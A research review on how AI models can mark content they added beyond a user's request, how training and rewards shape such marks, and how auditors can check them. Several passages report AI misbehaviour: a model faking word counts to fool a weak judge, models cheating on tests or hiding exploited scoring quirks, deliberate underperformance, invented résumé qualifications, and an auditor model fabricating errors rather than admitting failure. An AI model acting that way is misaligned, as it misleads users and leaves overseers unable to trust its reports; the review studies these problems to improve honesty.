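Citations are closer to origin marks than LaTeX is, and the evidence on them is mixed. *C²-Cite* (2026) reports that a model trained on answers with citation markers was less accurate than one trained on the same answers without them. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on answering questions with and without quoted evidence. On short factual questions about biomedicine, the score rose from 36.7 without citations to 52.6 with them, perhaps because the models had to find the relevant passage before quoting it. On yes-or-no questions from another test set, the score fell from 49.0 to 38.5 under the strictest citation format.

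Very fine-grained marking may harm the marks more than the answer. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four models cite passages of different lengths. Citation quality was a median of 40% higher at the best passage length, usually four to eight sentences, than when models cited single sentences. One sentence might name a person and the next describe the person's family, so a claim that draws on both isn't supported by either alone. Choosing the best length changed the accuracy of the answers by only −2.3% to +4.4%.

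These results favour writing the biography first and marking it in a second step. Comparing the draft with Hale's three details doesn't require a record of why the model wrote each part. The model can still make mistakes in the second step. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, by Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), compares citing during writing with citing afterwards and reports a trade-off between how much of the answer has citations and how many of them are correct.

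### Confident answers get better ratings

Findeis and colleagues also found that Chatbot Arena voters tended to prefer the more confident answer (a correlation of 0.10) and slightly disfavoured the one that admitted more uncertainty or limitations (−0.05). Both correlations are weak, and an answer that admits uncertainty may also be less helpful in other ways.

The penalty is clearer in *reward models*, which score answers during training in place of human judges. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) argue that a good reward model should rank answers as follows:

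r(C) ≥ r(C + U) ≥ r(I + U) ≥ r(I)

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on answers with and without a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A reward model should always score a correct answer above a wrong one, and should score a wrong answer higher with a hedge than without. All five tended to score wrong answers higher without the hedge. When the correct answer contained the hedge, their accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

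AI judges don't always penalise caution. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined answers about images that GPT-4V had rated. In pairs of answers with similar lengths, the higher-rated answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the lower-rated ones. The effect of caveats on training therefore depends on who or what rates the answers.

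A mark can also be a definite statement, such as "Your details don't mention an award." These studies don't show how people or reward models would rate a mark like that.

Colour coding can lower trust in an answer even when some of the colours signal confidence. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Some saw orange highlights on low-confidence passages, and others saw those plus green highlights on high-confidence passages. Both versions reduced trust and willingness to share the answer, although the drop was smaller with green included. Despite trusting the answer less, people who saw highlights also spent less time evaluating it.

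Lower acceptance is a benefit if the claims affected are wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers hedged every wrong answer and no correct ones. Acceptance of the wrong answers fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct answers fell only from 79% to 74%, which could be chance. When hedges were placed according to the AI's own uncertainty, 13 of the 42 hedged answers were correct, and the hedges made no reliable difference.

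A general disclaimer may avoid the penalty only because people ignore it. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants rated their trust in AI advice at an average of 3.94 out of 5 and generally found it credible, regardless of the disclaimer condition.

### What the résumé ratings measured

Invented details can also raise an output's rating. In Takano's résumé experiment, the judging model rated each rewrite from 1 to 5 on how well it fit the job advertisement, how specific it was and how well it read. These ratings did not measure whether the résumé was true.

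| | Plain pipeline | Strict prompt | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to the advertisement | 4.88 | 4.55 | 4.75 |
| Overall usefulness | 4.91 | 4.77 | 4.86 |
| True claims kept from the original | 97.6% | 99.2% | 99.4% |

The plain pipeline scored 0.33 points higher than the strict prompt on fit, a statistically significant difference. But its 60 résumés contained 237 new unsupported claims, and Takano concludes that part of the advantage came from invented qualifications. If an advertisement asks for five skills and the candidate has four, an honest résumé can't match all five, so the strict prompt's lower score is partly an accurate measure of how well the candidates fitted the jobs. The strict prompt also kept slightly more true content than the plain pipeline, so its cleaner results didn't come from leaving true content out.

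Human review seems to recover much of the lost fit, but the reviewed résumés still had about three times as many unsupported or altered claims as those from the strict prompt. Some of the recovered fit may therefore also come from invented claims.

Small differences between these ratings are inconclusive because the ratings came from an AI judge and were close to the maximum, and Takano didn't compare them with human ratings. The ratings also measure the effect of inventing less, not of marking, because none of the résumés were marked.

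To measure how useful marks are, researchers should rate the text after the user has corrected it and record how long the corrections took. Suppose a candidate needs 15 minutes to find and remove the false claims in an unmarked résumé, but only 5 in a marked one. If the corrected versions are equally good, the marks have saved ten minutes, even if the marked draft looked worse at first. Researchers should also count the false claims left in each version, since a candidate who misses some will finish sooner.

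A survey asking people whether they want marks could overstate how highly they would rate a page full of tags. Chen and colleagues analysed ratings from 1,396 participants, who gave factual, informative answers an average importance of 88.7 out of 100. Yet length, formatting and refusal language predicted their ratings at least as well as text-based measures of the qualities they said they valued. The measures of those qualities were crude, and participants did favour models that others considered strong on their priorities, so they weren't necessarily wrong about what they wanted.

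### When invention is the request

Fiction is the strongest case against marking. If Hale asks for a ghost story set in a hospital, the ghost, the corridor and the night porter are all invented, and that is what Hale wanted. Tagging each one would ruin the story without giving Hale any new information. Labels would harm satire even more, because a label in the middle of a joke explains it. They are also unnecessary in brainstorming, since someone who asks for 20 café names already knows that the model made them up.

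The exception covers only the invention the user asked for. A ghost story could include a real medicine with a made-up dose, and a list of café names could claim that no other business uses them. A satirical article could contain a false quotation from a real politician, which readers may believe once somebody copies it out of the article. The model could also change something Hale had specified, such as the ending. A short note about any of these would be useful without changing the text.

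Memoirs, speeches and marketing copy mix invention with claims about real people and products. A workable test for whether to mark a detail is whether somebody would take it as fact and care if it were false.

| Text | Can usually stay unmarked | Needs a mark in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Memoir of Hale's first night shift | The order of the scenes | A conversation with a patient that Hale never mentioned |
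| Hale's retirement speech | A joke about hospital coffee | A made-up story about a colleague in the audience |
| Advertisement for a clinic | "A warm welcome awaits" | "Trusted by 2,000 families" |

Memoir is the hardest of the three. Readers may accept that a writer reconstructed a conversation from years ago, but Hale needs to know whether the words came from memory or the model. Even Hale may not be able to check whether it was raining that night. A plausible detail could start to feel like a memory, since people in Zindulka and colleagues' experiment often remembered a chatbot's ideas as their own.

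For the speech, the marks are useful only to the speaker, who can't read them aloud. In the advertisement, "a warm welcome" is ordinary sales talk, but customers might rely on the number of families, and the clinic would have to support it.

### Marks outside the text

Storing the marks separately from the text avoids most of the damage to the prose. They could go in a machine-readable record, for example, which Hale can show while editing and hide afterwards. The model can also write the biography before adding the marks, which reduces the risk that annotating will make the writing worse.

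Marks on demand stay hidden until the reader asks for an explanation. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) tested such a design for citations, in which readers open the evidence for a claim one step at a time without leaving the answer. Participants revised AI-written claims substantially better than with a chatbot for discussing papers, and with comparable effort. But the task required them to examine the claims, and someone who sees nothing wrong with "award-winning" has no reason to click on it. A short visible line, such as "3 details to check", would give Hale a reason to look and add only four words.

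Writers can also keep the marks visible while they edit and remove them before publication. This suits speeches and memoirs, but as with inline tags, removing a mark leaves the invented claim in the text. The software could therefore keep each mark until Hale has confirmed, changed or deleted the claim.

Removing the marks can destroy the only record of where a claim came from. If someone later complains to the conference about the award, Hale and the programme editor may not remember who added it. The software could save the marked draft with Hale's decisions and link it to the published version. That record may contain private material, such as Hale's original request or a rejected story about a patient, so Hale might reasonably keep it rather than send it to the editor.

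## Can models be trained to mark their own additions?

A model can be trained to attach accurate marks when a program or a person can compare each mark with a source text. It is much harder to train a model to report correctly why it wrote something. The closest work trains models to label how a source supports each sentence, to ask about gaps in a request, or to write a separate report on their mistakes.

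Training of this kind usually has two stages. In *supervised training*, the model learns to imitate example answers. In *reinforcement learning*, it writes its own answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. Both stages need examples in which each part has a known origin.

### Where the labels come from

People can label examples by hand, but the work is slow and they often disagree, as TROVE's annotators did. Researchers can avoid much of the disagreement by deleting facts from the source themselves. Suppose Robin Hale's notes mention a nursing prize, and a biography based on them says "award-winning". If a researcher deletes the prize from the notes and keeps the biography, the researcher knows that "award-winning" is now an addition. The researcher also has to mark the phrase or replace it with a blank, because a model that imitated the unchanged biography would learn to invent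 awards.

Wu, Khaku and colleagues (2025), in *ClarifyCoder*, produced 29,896 training examples in a similar way. They had Google's Gemini rewrite 10,000 programming problems to be ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, and then write questions that would recover the lost information. Rewriting doesn't always create a gap, though. In their separate test set, some altered descriptions that an automatic label would have counted as having gaps were still too clear to prompt a question, and the researchers had to reword them.

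Software can also record edits as they happen. *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark* (Bsharat, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started with 15,722 human-written essays, news articles, government reports and scientific abstracts. AI models revised each document in eight steps, beginning with 15% of the sentences and ending with all of them. Each version builds on the one before, so the record shows which sentences a model has revised.

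These labels show who wrote the wording, not where the facts came from. The models were instructed to keep all names, numbers and facts and to add nothing unsupported. By the last version, every sentence counts as AI text, although nearly all the information should still be the human author's. Every word in a revised sentence also gets the AI label, even if the model didn't change it. The same method could label additions if the model were instructed to insert a particular new fact and the software recorded where the model put it.

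### GenProve

*GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to label its sentences as it writes them. The model receives a question and several documents. After each sentence of its answer, it writes a tag with the numbers of the document and the supporting sentence, plus one of three labels from TROVE: quotation, compression or inference. If Hale's details were one of the documents, "works in health care" would get a tag with the number of the sentence about nursing and the label "inference".

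GPT-4o proposed the tags for the training examples, and people corrected or discarded them in two rounds of checking. The result has about 11,500 tags, roughly four per answer. In the supervised stage, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, learned to imitate the tagged answers. Wei and colleagues then used a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to the same question and training shifts it towards the ones that score above the group's average. The score is

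R = αR_text + βR_tags

where α and β set the balance between the two parts. R_text measures how closely each sentence matches the wording of the most similar sentence in the reference answer. R_tags is an F1 score for the tags, and a link counts only if the document, sentence and label are all correct. Suppose the reference links a sentence to two sources, one as a quotation and one as an inference. A model that finds both sources but calls both links quotations has one right out of two, and scores 0.5 for that sentence.

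Wei and colleagues compared the trained model with 14 others that received only instructions. The table shows three of them, including Qwen3-8B before training. An AI judge gave the scores out of 5.

| | Qwen3-8B | GLM-4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GenProve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for tags (out of 100) | 32.5 | 44.6 | 42.9 | 51.2 |
| Quotation | 3.42 | 4.13 | 4.33 | 4.43 |
| Compression | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.09 | 2.45 |
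| Inference | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 1.40 |
| Quality of the text | 4.02 | 4.29 | 4.24 | 3.98 |

Training improved the tags a lot and left the quality of the text almost unchanged. GenProve labelled inferences better than every other model, but still poorly. Inferences are harder to recognise than quotations because they may share no words with their source. Poor labelling of inferences is a serious weakness for marking additions, because inferred content is the closest to invention.

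GenProve probably leads partly because it was trained on examples from the same collection as the test. Those examples showed how the annotators distinguished compression from inference, while the other models had only a description and an example.

Most of the improvement in the tags came from imitation. The F1 score was 50.5 after the supervised stage alone, and reinforcement learning added less than a point. It did more for the judge's overall score, which rose from 2.62 to 3.14. When Wei and colleagues rewarded only the tags, F1 rose to 60.3, but the answers became much less like the reference answers and the overall score fell to 2.71, so a model can evidently raise its tag score by writing a worse answer.

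GenProve has no label for unsupported content. Wei and colleagues dropped TROVE's "others" category because it was rare and vague, and the checkers removed any example with an unsupported claim. The reward wouldn't penalize a false tag on an invented sentence either. R_tags matches each sentence in the reference answer to the closest generated sentence, so it usually skips a generated sentence that has no counterpart in the reference. If the model added a sentence about an award and cited Hale's job as the source, R_text would fall, but the false citation wouldn't reduce the reward any further.

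### Learning to ask instead

The ClarifyCoder examples instead teach a model to ask a question about a gap before writing any code. Wu and colleagues used them for supervised training of DeepSeek Coder, a small programming model. On unclear problems, the share of responses that asked a question rose from 24% to 64%, and the share that asked a good one rose from 21% to 52%, according to an AI judge.

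After training, the model's code got worse. Once it had answers to its questions, its programs passed all the tests on the first attempt 29% of the time, down from 42%. Its score on ordinary, complete problems didn't fall, so it hadn't lost its general programming ability. The loss was concentrated in contradictory problems, where the original model had seldom needed to ask. The original model asked about these 2% of the time and passed 67%, while the trained model asked 49% of the time and passed 36%. On incomplete problems, the pass rate stayed at 32% although the trained model asked far more often.

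Training a model to ask a question is easier than training it to mark its additions, because each training example needs only one decision. But the instructions allowed the model only to ask or to write code, so it never learned to write the code and state its assumption, which was the better option for many moderate risks in the earlier comparison.

### What the reward teaches

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to mark too little or too much. Suppose a draft of Hale's biography contains ten claims, two of them invented, and a judge gives it 10 points for the writing. The judge then deducts half a point for each visible mark because it interrupts the prose. The table compares four things the model could do under four reward rules.

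| Rule | Mark nothing | Mark the two inventions | Mark all ten claims | Leave the inventions out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | 10 | 9 | 5 | 10 |
| Plus 1 for every mark | 10 | 11 | 15 | 10 |
| Plus 1 for a correct mark, minus 1 for a wrong one | 10 | 11 | −1 | 10 |
| Minus 1 for each missing or wrong mark | 8 | 9 | −3 | 10 |

If the score depends only on the writing, honest marks lower it and the model learns to omit them. If every mark earns credit, the model learns to mark everything. If only correct marks earn credit, an honestly marked invention is worth more than no invention, so the model could make up details in order to mark them. The last rule avoids this because marking can never raise a draft's score above that of a draft that needs no marks.

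Even that rule can fail if inventions make the writing look better, as they seem to have done in Takano's résumé ratings. If each invention added a point, inventing details and marking them would score 11, compared with 10 for leaving them out. Unmarked inventions would at least still score lower than marked ones. The rule also requires a judge that can identify invented claims, and the model would learn to hide the inventions that the judge tends to miss.

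A reward that ignores disclosure doesn't always reduce it. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) first taught a small Qwen model to admit when its answer to an arithmetic puzzle was wrong. Then they trained it 20 times with a reward for correct answers only. Across runs, it solved 34% to 49% of the puzzles but admitted anywhere from 26% to 90% of its failures. The admission rate rose in ten runs and fell in ten. Even when the researchers restarted training from one saved midpoint and changed only the later randomness, the final admission rates ranged from 11% to 88%.

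A company that trains a model once and finds that it marks its additions can't assume the next version will too, even if that version performs equally well on everything else. Smaller tests on the Gemma and Phi models didn't show such a wide spread, so the problem isn't universal.

Feng and colleagues also tested what makes a habit last. When the examples contained the phrase "Thanks for the question" with no rule about when to use it, its frequency after training ranged from 0 to 90%. When a label in the prompt determined whether to use the phrase, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. By analogy, a specific rule such as "mark every date that the user didn't supply" should last better than a general tendency to mention assumptions.

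Penalising the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on failed answers also helped, roughly halving the spread in admission rates, though the smallest models solved fewer puzzles. A direct reward for admissions can work too, but only while the model still makes some, because reinforcement learning can't strengthen behaviour that never appears in the model's answers. This is a good reason to begin with supervised examples of marks, as GenProve did.

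### A report with its own reward

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward disclosure independently of the answer. After answering, the model is prompted to write a second text, a *confession*, which a separate reward model scores only for honesty. The confession can't change the answer's score, so a model that cheated on a task keeps any reward it got by cheating and receives more for admitting it.

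The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls. For Hale's biography, it could list the instruction to use only the supplied facts and mark the award as a violation. The judgement calls could include writing in the third person and using "she". The biography itself would have no tags, but Hale would benefit only if the product displayed the confession.

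OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and gave it tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4% of all cases, including those where it followed its instructions. If it had broken instructions in a fifth of cases, for example, it would have failed to admit about 22% of its violations.

In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to grade both the answer and the confession. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge often accepted these false counts. But by the end of training, the model admitted nearly every failure in its confessions, although the judge of the confessions was just as easy to fool.

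Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that this happens because telling the truth is usually easier than lying convincingly. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so cheating earns more reward. If a lie in the confession would also succeed half the time, an honest admission earns more as long as the judge can verify it more than half the time. That should often be possible, because the model can point to the exact line where it cheated.

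The argument suits invented details well, because a judge can verify "the award isn't in the user's details" just by reading the request. But it only explains why a model would admit something it can recognise, and OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from real confusion, such as not realising there had been a mistake. Barak and colleagues add that a model might be honest only about what it is asked to confess. If the form has no question about unsupported facts, the model might not mention the award.

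Training also made confessions look worse in one test, where models could avoid a restriction by answering badly on purpose. The trained model often admitted to giving wrong answers but not why it gave them, though the post calls most of these cases borderline.

### What has followed confessions

Asking a model for a separate report without training it to write one is much less effective. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, gave gpt-5.6-sol 100 logs of an AI agent's work. In each log, a database accepted a query but never returned the results, and the user then asked a question that only those results could answer. The model had to answer the question and add a structured record with a section for anything unresolved.

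The record and the answer mentioned the missing results in the same 30 of 100 cases, and both left them out in the other 70. Yet in a preliminary check, when Rocchia asked the model directly whether any data was missing, it answered yes for all 110 logs. The section for unresolved matters also did harm, because the model wrote in 70 of the records that nothing remained open, and a reader would be better off with no record than with that false assurance.

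The simpler instruction "Be honest in your response" improved the answers more. The number that omitted the problem fell from 73 to 9, though most of the other answers mentioned it and still relied on the old data. An AI judge classified the answers, and a human check supported its distinction between omitting and mentioning the problem. Rocchia tested only one model, which wrote the record right after the answer and may have copied from it.

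In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) trained a separate reviewer inside the model. They added a small set of weights that stay off while the model answers and switch on afterwards to review it. Training the reviewer therefore can't make the answers worse, which is a risk with confessions because they use the same weights as the answers.

The test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit made-up quirks in a scoring system and never to admit it. One quirk was a preference for answers that mention the populations of countries. The model admitted none of this behaviour without the extra weights, but with them it flagged 96.6% of the affected answers and passed 95.3% of the clean ones. An ordinary Llama model that read the same answers flagged 46.1%.

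The gap shows that the reviewer used knowledge the ordinary model lacked, but not that it could remember writing a particular answer. The knowledge of the quirks was in the weights, so another copy of the model might have spotted them just as well. In fact, the reviewer was less accurate in a variant that let it read the model's original internal state unchanged.

### Can a model know where its content came from?

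A model can check its draft against Hale's details by comparing the two texts and reporting that the award appears only in the draft. This requires no self-knowledge, so any other model could do it too. To report *why* it wrote "award-winning", the model would need access to the process that produced the phrase. Training can reward accurate comparison because a judge can repeat it, but nobody has a reliable way to check a model's account of why it wrote something.

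Models sometimes lose track of who supplied what. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested six open models on pairs of words in which either the researchers or the model supplied the second word. When asked about a word's origin immediately, the models always recognised their own words. When asked after a series of pairs, they recognised only 48% of them, about what guessing would achieve. Without feedback, the figure was 38%, so the models more often attributed their own words to the user. In a long conversation, this kind of error would lead a model to mark its own invention as a request. However, the models tested are fairly old, and chat software already records who wrote each word, so it could supply the answer.

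Readers can't tell from the chat record whether the model took a fact from a document or from its training. If Hale uploads an article that mentions the award, the model might take that detail from the article or from a web page it was trained on. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) points out that the output would look the same in both cases.

*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested how models that have just answered a question report whether the answer came from a document or their own knowledge. A model stores numbers for each word it reads or writes and uses them to produce later words. After four models had answered, the researchers swapped or deleted the numbers stored for the document, and the models' reports never changed. But when the researchers replaced the numbers for the question and answer with those from a run with a different document, every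 report changed to match that run, even though the words of the question and answer stayed the same.

The model's report therefore depends on a trace left by the earlier work, not on a fresh comparison with the document. That is some evidence that the model has access to an internal cause, but the trace might record only that a relevant document was available, not that the model used it. Afendulev and colleagues also kept only runs in which the model gave the expected report, so they didn't measure how often such reports are right. For marking, the result suggests that asking "Where did this come from?" is risky. A model that answers from an old trace could be wrong even when it has the document, so the instruction should tell it to find the supporting sentence.

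Evidence on models' wider self-knowledge is mixed. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined experiments in which models seemed to read their own internal states. In one type of experiment, models predicted labels that researchers had calculated from those states. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well or better, so the models may have worked out the labels from the text. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives a similar example. A model correctly reported how random its output was set to be, but another model could tell equally well from the text.

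Some results are more favourable. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained models to give random weights to the factors in a decision, and the models then reported those weights accurately. The researchers had set the weights themselves, so they could check the models' reports. The models might have been recalling something they had learned about themselves rather than observing a decision as it happened, but an accurate account of a habit would still be useful to users.

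Models' everyday explanations are less reliable. Dietz and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet used hints hidden in questions but mentioned them in its reasoning only 25% of the time. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models which changes to a text would have changed their decision. Larger models were right more often, but asking them to give their reasons first made their explanations more like human ones and less accurate about the models' own decisions.

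The three classes depend on what supports the content, not on what caused the model to write it, so a trainer can check the mark "guess" on "she" by reading the three details Hale supplied. But if the model explains that it chose "she" because Robin is usually a woman's name, the trainer can't confirm this from the text, and the experiments with nurses and pronouns suggest that the job was the more likely cause.

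## How can an auditor check the marks?

An auditor could be a researcher, a regulator or a company's own testing team. To check a model's marks, the auditor has to work out independently which details are additions, then count how many of them the model marked. The counting is easy, but every method of identifying additions misses some kinds.

### Precision, recall and the figure they hide

Precision is the share of marked details that the model actually added, and recall is the share of added details that it marked. Suppose a one-page profile of Robin Hale contains 40 details, and the model marks eight of them as additions.

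| | Marked | Unmarked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 1 | 24 | 25 |
| Inferred | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Invented | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| All details | 8 | 32 | 40 |

Seven of the eight marks are right, so precision is 87.5%. The profile has 15 additions, so recall is 7/15, or about 47%. But only one of the five invented details has a mark, so recall on invented details is 20%.

An audit should report that last figure separately, because precision and overall recall can stay the same or improve while inventions go unmarked. If the model had marked all five invented details and only two inferred ones, precision and overall recall would have been the same, but Hale would have been warned about every baseless claim. If it had kept its eight marks and added the other four inferred details, precision would have risen to 92% and recall to 73%, with four inventions still unmarked. Inferred details, such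 as the formal tone, are often harmless and easy to list, so a model can score well overall by marking only those.

In this example, the marks don't help Hale find inventions. One of the 8 marked details is invented, and so are 4 of the 32 unmarked ones, so the rate is one in eight for both. Hale would do just as well by checking eight details at random.

One profile is also too little evidence to estimate recall on invented details. With one success in five, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 62%. An auditor would need about 60 invented details, or a dozen profiles like this one, to narrow it to roughly ten percentage points either way.

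The auditor should decide what counts as one detail before looking at the marks, since "over ten years on busy wards" could count as one detail or two. The auditor should also count omissions separately, because if the model drops "acting" from "acting ward manager", the missing word isn't among the 40 details.

### Comparing each detail with the request

The most direct test is to look for words in the request that support each detail. A person can do this for a short biography, but a large audit usually needs a language model as the judge.

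Model judges tend to miss some kinds of addition. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) examined 150 unsupported or conflicting details that each judge had failed to detect. Some were true facts missing from the source text. These facts were mostly in the judges' stored knowledge already, which may be why the judges didn't flag them. A judge could similarly pass "Leeds, one of England's largest cities" although Hale typed only "Leeds".

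Judges' mistakes can make the marks look better than they are. Suppose the judge finds only two of the five inventions in Hale's profile, including the only one the model marked. The audit would then report a recall of 50% on invented details instead of 20%. This is likely when the judge and the model being tested are similar, because both tend to overlook the same plausible claims.

The judge can also struggle to trace sentences to their sources when the source text is long. When Zhu and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro whole documents for this task, it scored 9.6 out of 100 overall. It scored 51.2 when a search tool first picked out likely source sentences. Newer models probably handle long texts better, but an auditor can still help the judge by searching first. But if the search misses the supporting sentence, the judge may mark a requested detail as invented.

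People also disagree about embellishment. If Hale typed "nurse" and the model wrote "dedicated nurse", one reader sees ordinary politeness and another sees a claim about Hale's character. Takano's labels differed from the judging model's only in cases like this. More careful reading won't settle such cases, so two people should label a sample separately, and the audit should report how often they agreed.

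It should also give the score under both a strict and a lenient rule, because a developer who reported only the lenient score could claim an improvement without changing the model. If two of the four unmarked inventions in Hale's profile were embellishments like "dedicated", a lenient auditor would count three inventions instead of five, and the model's recall would rise from 20% to 33%.

### Planting traps

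An auditor can avoid some of these judgements by choosing plausible facts that are absent from the input and checking whether the output includes them. Takano's résumé study used a list of such facts. For Hale's biography, the auditor could supply a conference form that asks for "awards and languages", along with personal details that mention neither. Any award or language in the draft would then be invented, and the auditor would only have to check whether it is marked.

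Some researchers instead put false information in the input. *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* (2025) used made-up experts, such as a professor at a non-existent institute in Zurich, as well as false claims and technical-sounding terms. GPT-5.1 wrote them, and the researchers checked by hand and on Google Scholar that they didn't exist. This tests whether a model accepts a falsehood, but it is a poor way to test whether the model marks its own additions. If the request mentions the professor and the model repeats the name, the name counts as requested content even though the professor doesn't exist. To test the marks, the auditor should leave a fact out of the request and set a task that calls for it.

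*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) found that models adopted unsupported statements they could use in their task, but not equally coherent ones they couldn't use. Missing facts probably work in a similar way. A model has an obvious use for an award in a speaker's biography but none for a fishing licence, so it would score perfectly on a trap about a fishing licence and the auditor would learn nothing. The DDFT researchers also acknowledge that they didn't measure how difficult their traps were, which makes it hard to compare scores from different sets of traps.

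A trap tests the marks only if the model invents something in response. Claude Fable 5 did so in 10.5% of Takano's traps. At that rate, an auditor would need about 570 traps to collect 60 inventions. Traps also cover only the inventions that the auditor thought of. For example, a model could avoid inventing awards but still add "over ten years' experience".

Planted errors can also test the judge. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) put three errors into each of 150 academic papers: a misspelling, a reversed claim (such as "robust" changed to "fragile") and an absurd phrase (such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain"). They then asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of the papers.

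| Test | Papers | Planted errors | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paper at a time | 2 | 6 | 50% |
| Batches of 3 and 7 | 10 | 30 | 60% |
| Six batches of 8 | 48 | 144 | 2.8% |

In the large test, the model returned neat tables of errors that weren't in the papers instead of reporting that it had failed. These false errors included a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster", and came with page numbers and reasons. The size of the task may not have caused this, because the model had to fetch every paper from a web address and may have failed to open them. The study also used only one model and one run per test.

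An auditor can easily catch made-up findings by having ordinary software check that each reported phrase appears in the text. Missed errors are harder to deal with. In the two smaller tests, the model found 9 of 12 absurd phrases but only 6 of 12 reversed claims. These samples are too small to prove a difference, but they suggest that absurd errors would make a judge look more reliable than it is. Planted errors should therefore resemble the additions the judge has to find, such as a believable award.

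### Removing an instruction

The auditor can also delete one part of the request, run the request again and see whether a detail disappears. If the auditor deletes Leeds from Hale's request and the new draft doesn't mention it, the city came from the request.

A single new draft could differ by chance, so it is better to measure how much the deletion changes the probability of the original words. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) defines the importance of one part of a prompt as

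A = log [P(response | full prompt) / P(response | prompt without that part)]

A score of zero means the part made no difference. Suppose the model writes "she" with a probability of 90% given all of Hale's details, but 60% without the word "nurse". The score for "nurse" is then log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. This score is evidence that the job influenced the pronoun, and it would be much more reliable than the model's own explanation of its choice.

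But the test shows what caused a detail, which may differ from what supports it. "Award-winning" might disappear when the auditor deletes "conference speaker", because the model associates speakers with awards, but the award is still invented. If Hale requests a formal tone that the model would have used anyway, the tone stays when the auditor deletes the request. Deleting one of two mentions of Leeds wouldn't remove the city from the output either.

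Testing every part of a long request in this way takes one run per part. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduced the number of runs by removing many sentences at once:

1. Remove a random selection of the source sentences and calculate the probability that the model would still write the original statement.
2. Repeat this with other random selections, typically 32 times in all.
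3. Find the weights that best predict the probability from which sentences were present.

The prediction has the form

log [p / (1 − p)] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_dv_d

Here p is the probability of the statement, b is a constant, and vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was present and 0 if it wasn't. A large weight wᵢ means the statement depended heavily on that sentence. The method favours solutions in which most weights are zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough to find the two important sentences among 98.

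Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models, where it matched or beat simpler methods. ContextCite can also help an auditor find misreadings. If a model turned "nominated for a nursing prize" into "award-winning", a search for supporting text might find nothing, but ContextCite should point to the sentence about the nomination. If no sentence has much weight, the statement probably came from the model's training.

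The formula assumes that the effects of sentences add up. If two sentences both mention the prize, removing either one changes little, but removing both changes a lot. Adding their separate effects can't represent this well. The method also needs the probabilities of the model's words, which many commercial services don't provide.

### Newer removal methods

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate the effect of deleting each token without running a separate test for each one. They gradually mask parts of the prompt inside the model and use calculus to work out how the output would respond. If ε is the error the auditor will accept, the number of runs grows in proportion to

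√log(1/ε) / ε

The length of the prompt doesn't appear in this formula, so a long document needs no more runs than a short one, although each run takes more computation than producing an ordinary answer. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method with the same kind of access can work with substantially fewer runs. Earlier shortcuts lack such a guarantee and can fail when parts of the prompt interact.

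The guarantee depends on a condition called stability, which roughly means that complicated interactions between many parts of the prompt have little effect. Liaw and colleagues found results consistent with stability in Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, so it is unclear how well the guarantee holds for the largest models. The method also requires access to the model's internal calculations. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) proposes a method for commercial models that hide those calculations.

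In a conversation, the model may also take a detail from its own earlier message. Suppose it suggests an award in its second message, includes it in a summary and then copies it into the biography. A test that traces a detail back only one step would probably stop at the summary, so the award could appear to have a basis in the conversation.

*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) presents a tool that traces such details back to their sources. The tool finds the earlier messages that a phrase depends on. If the model wrote one of them, the tool looks for that message's own sources, and it continues until it reaches the user's messages or the system's instructions. When it reaches data from an outside program, it traces the model's request for that data.

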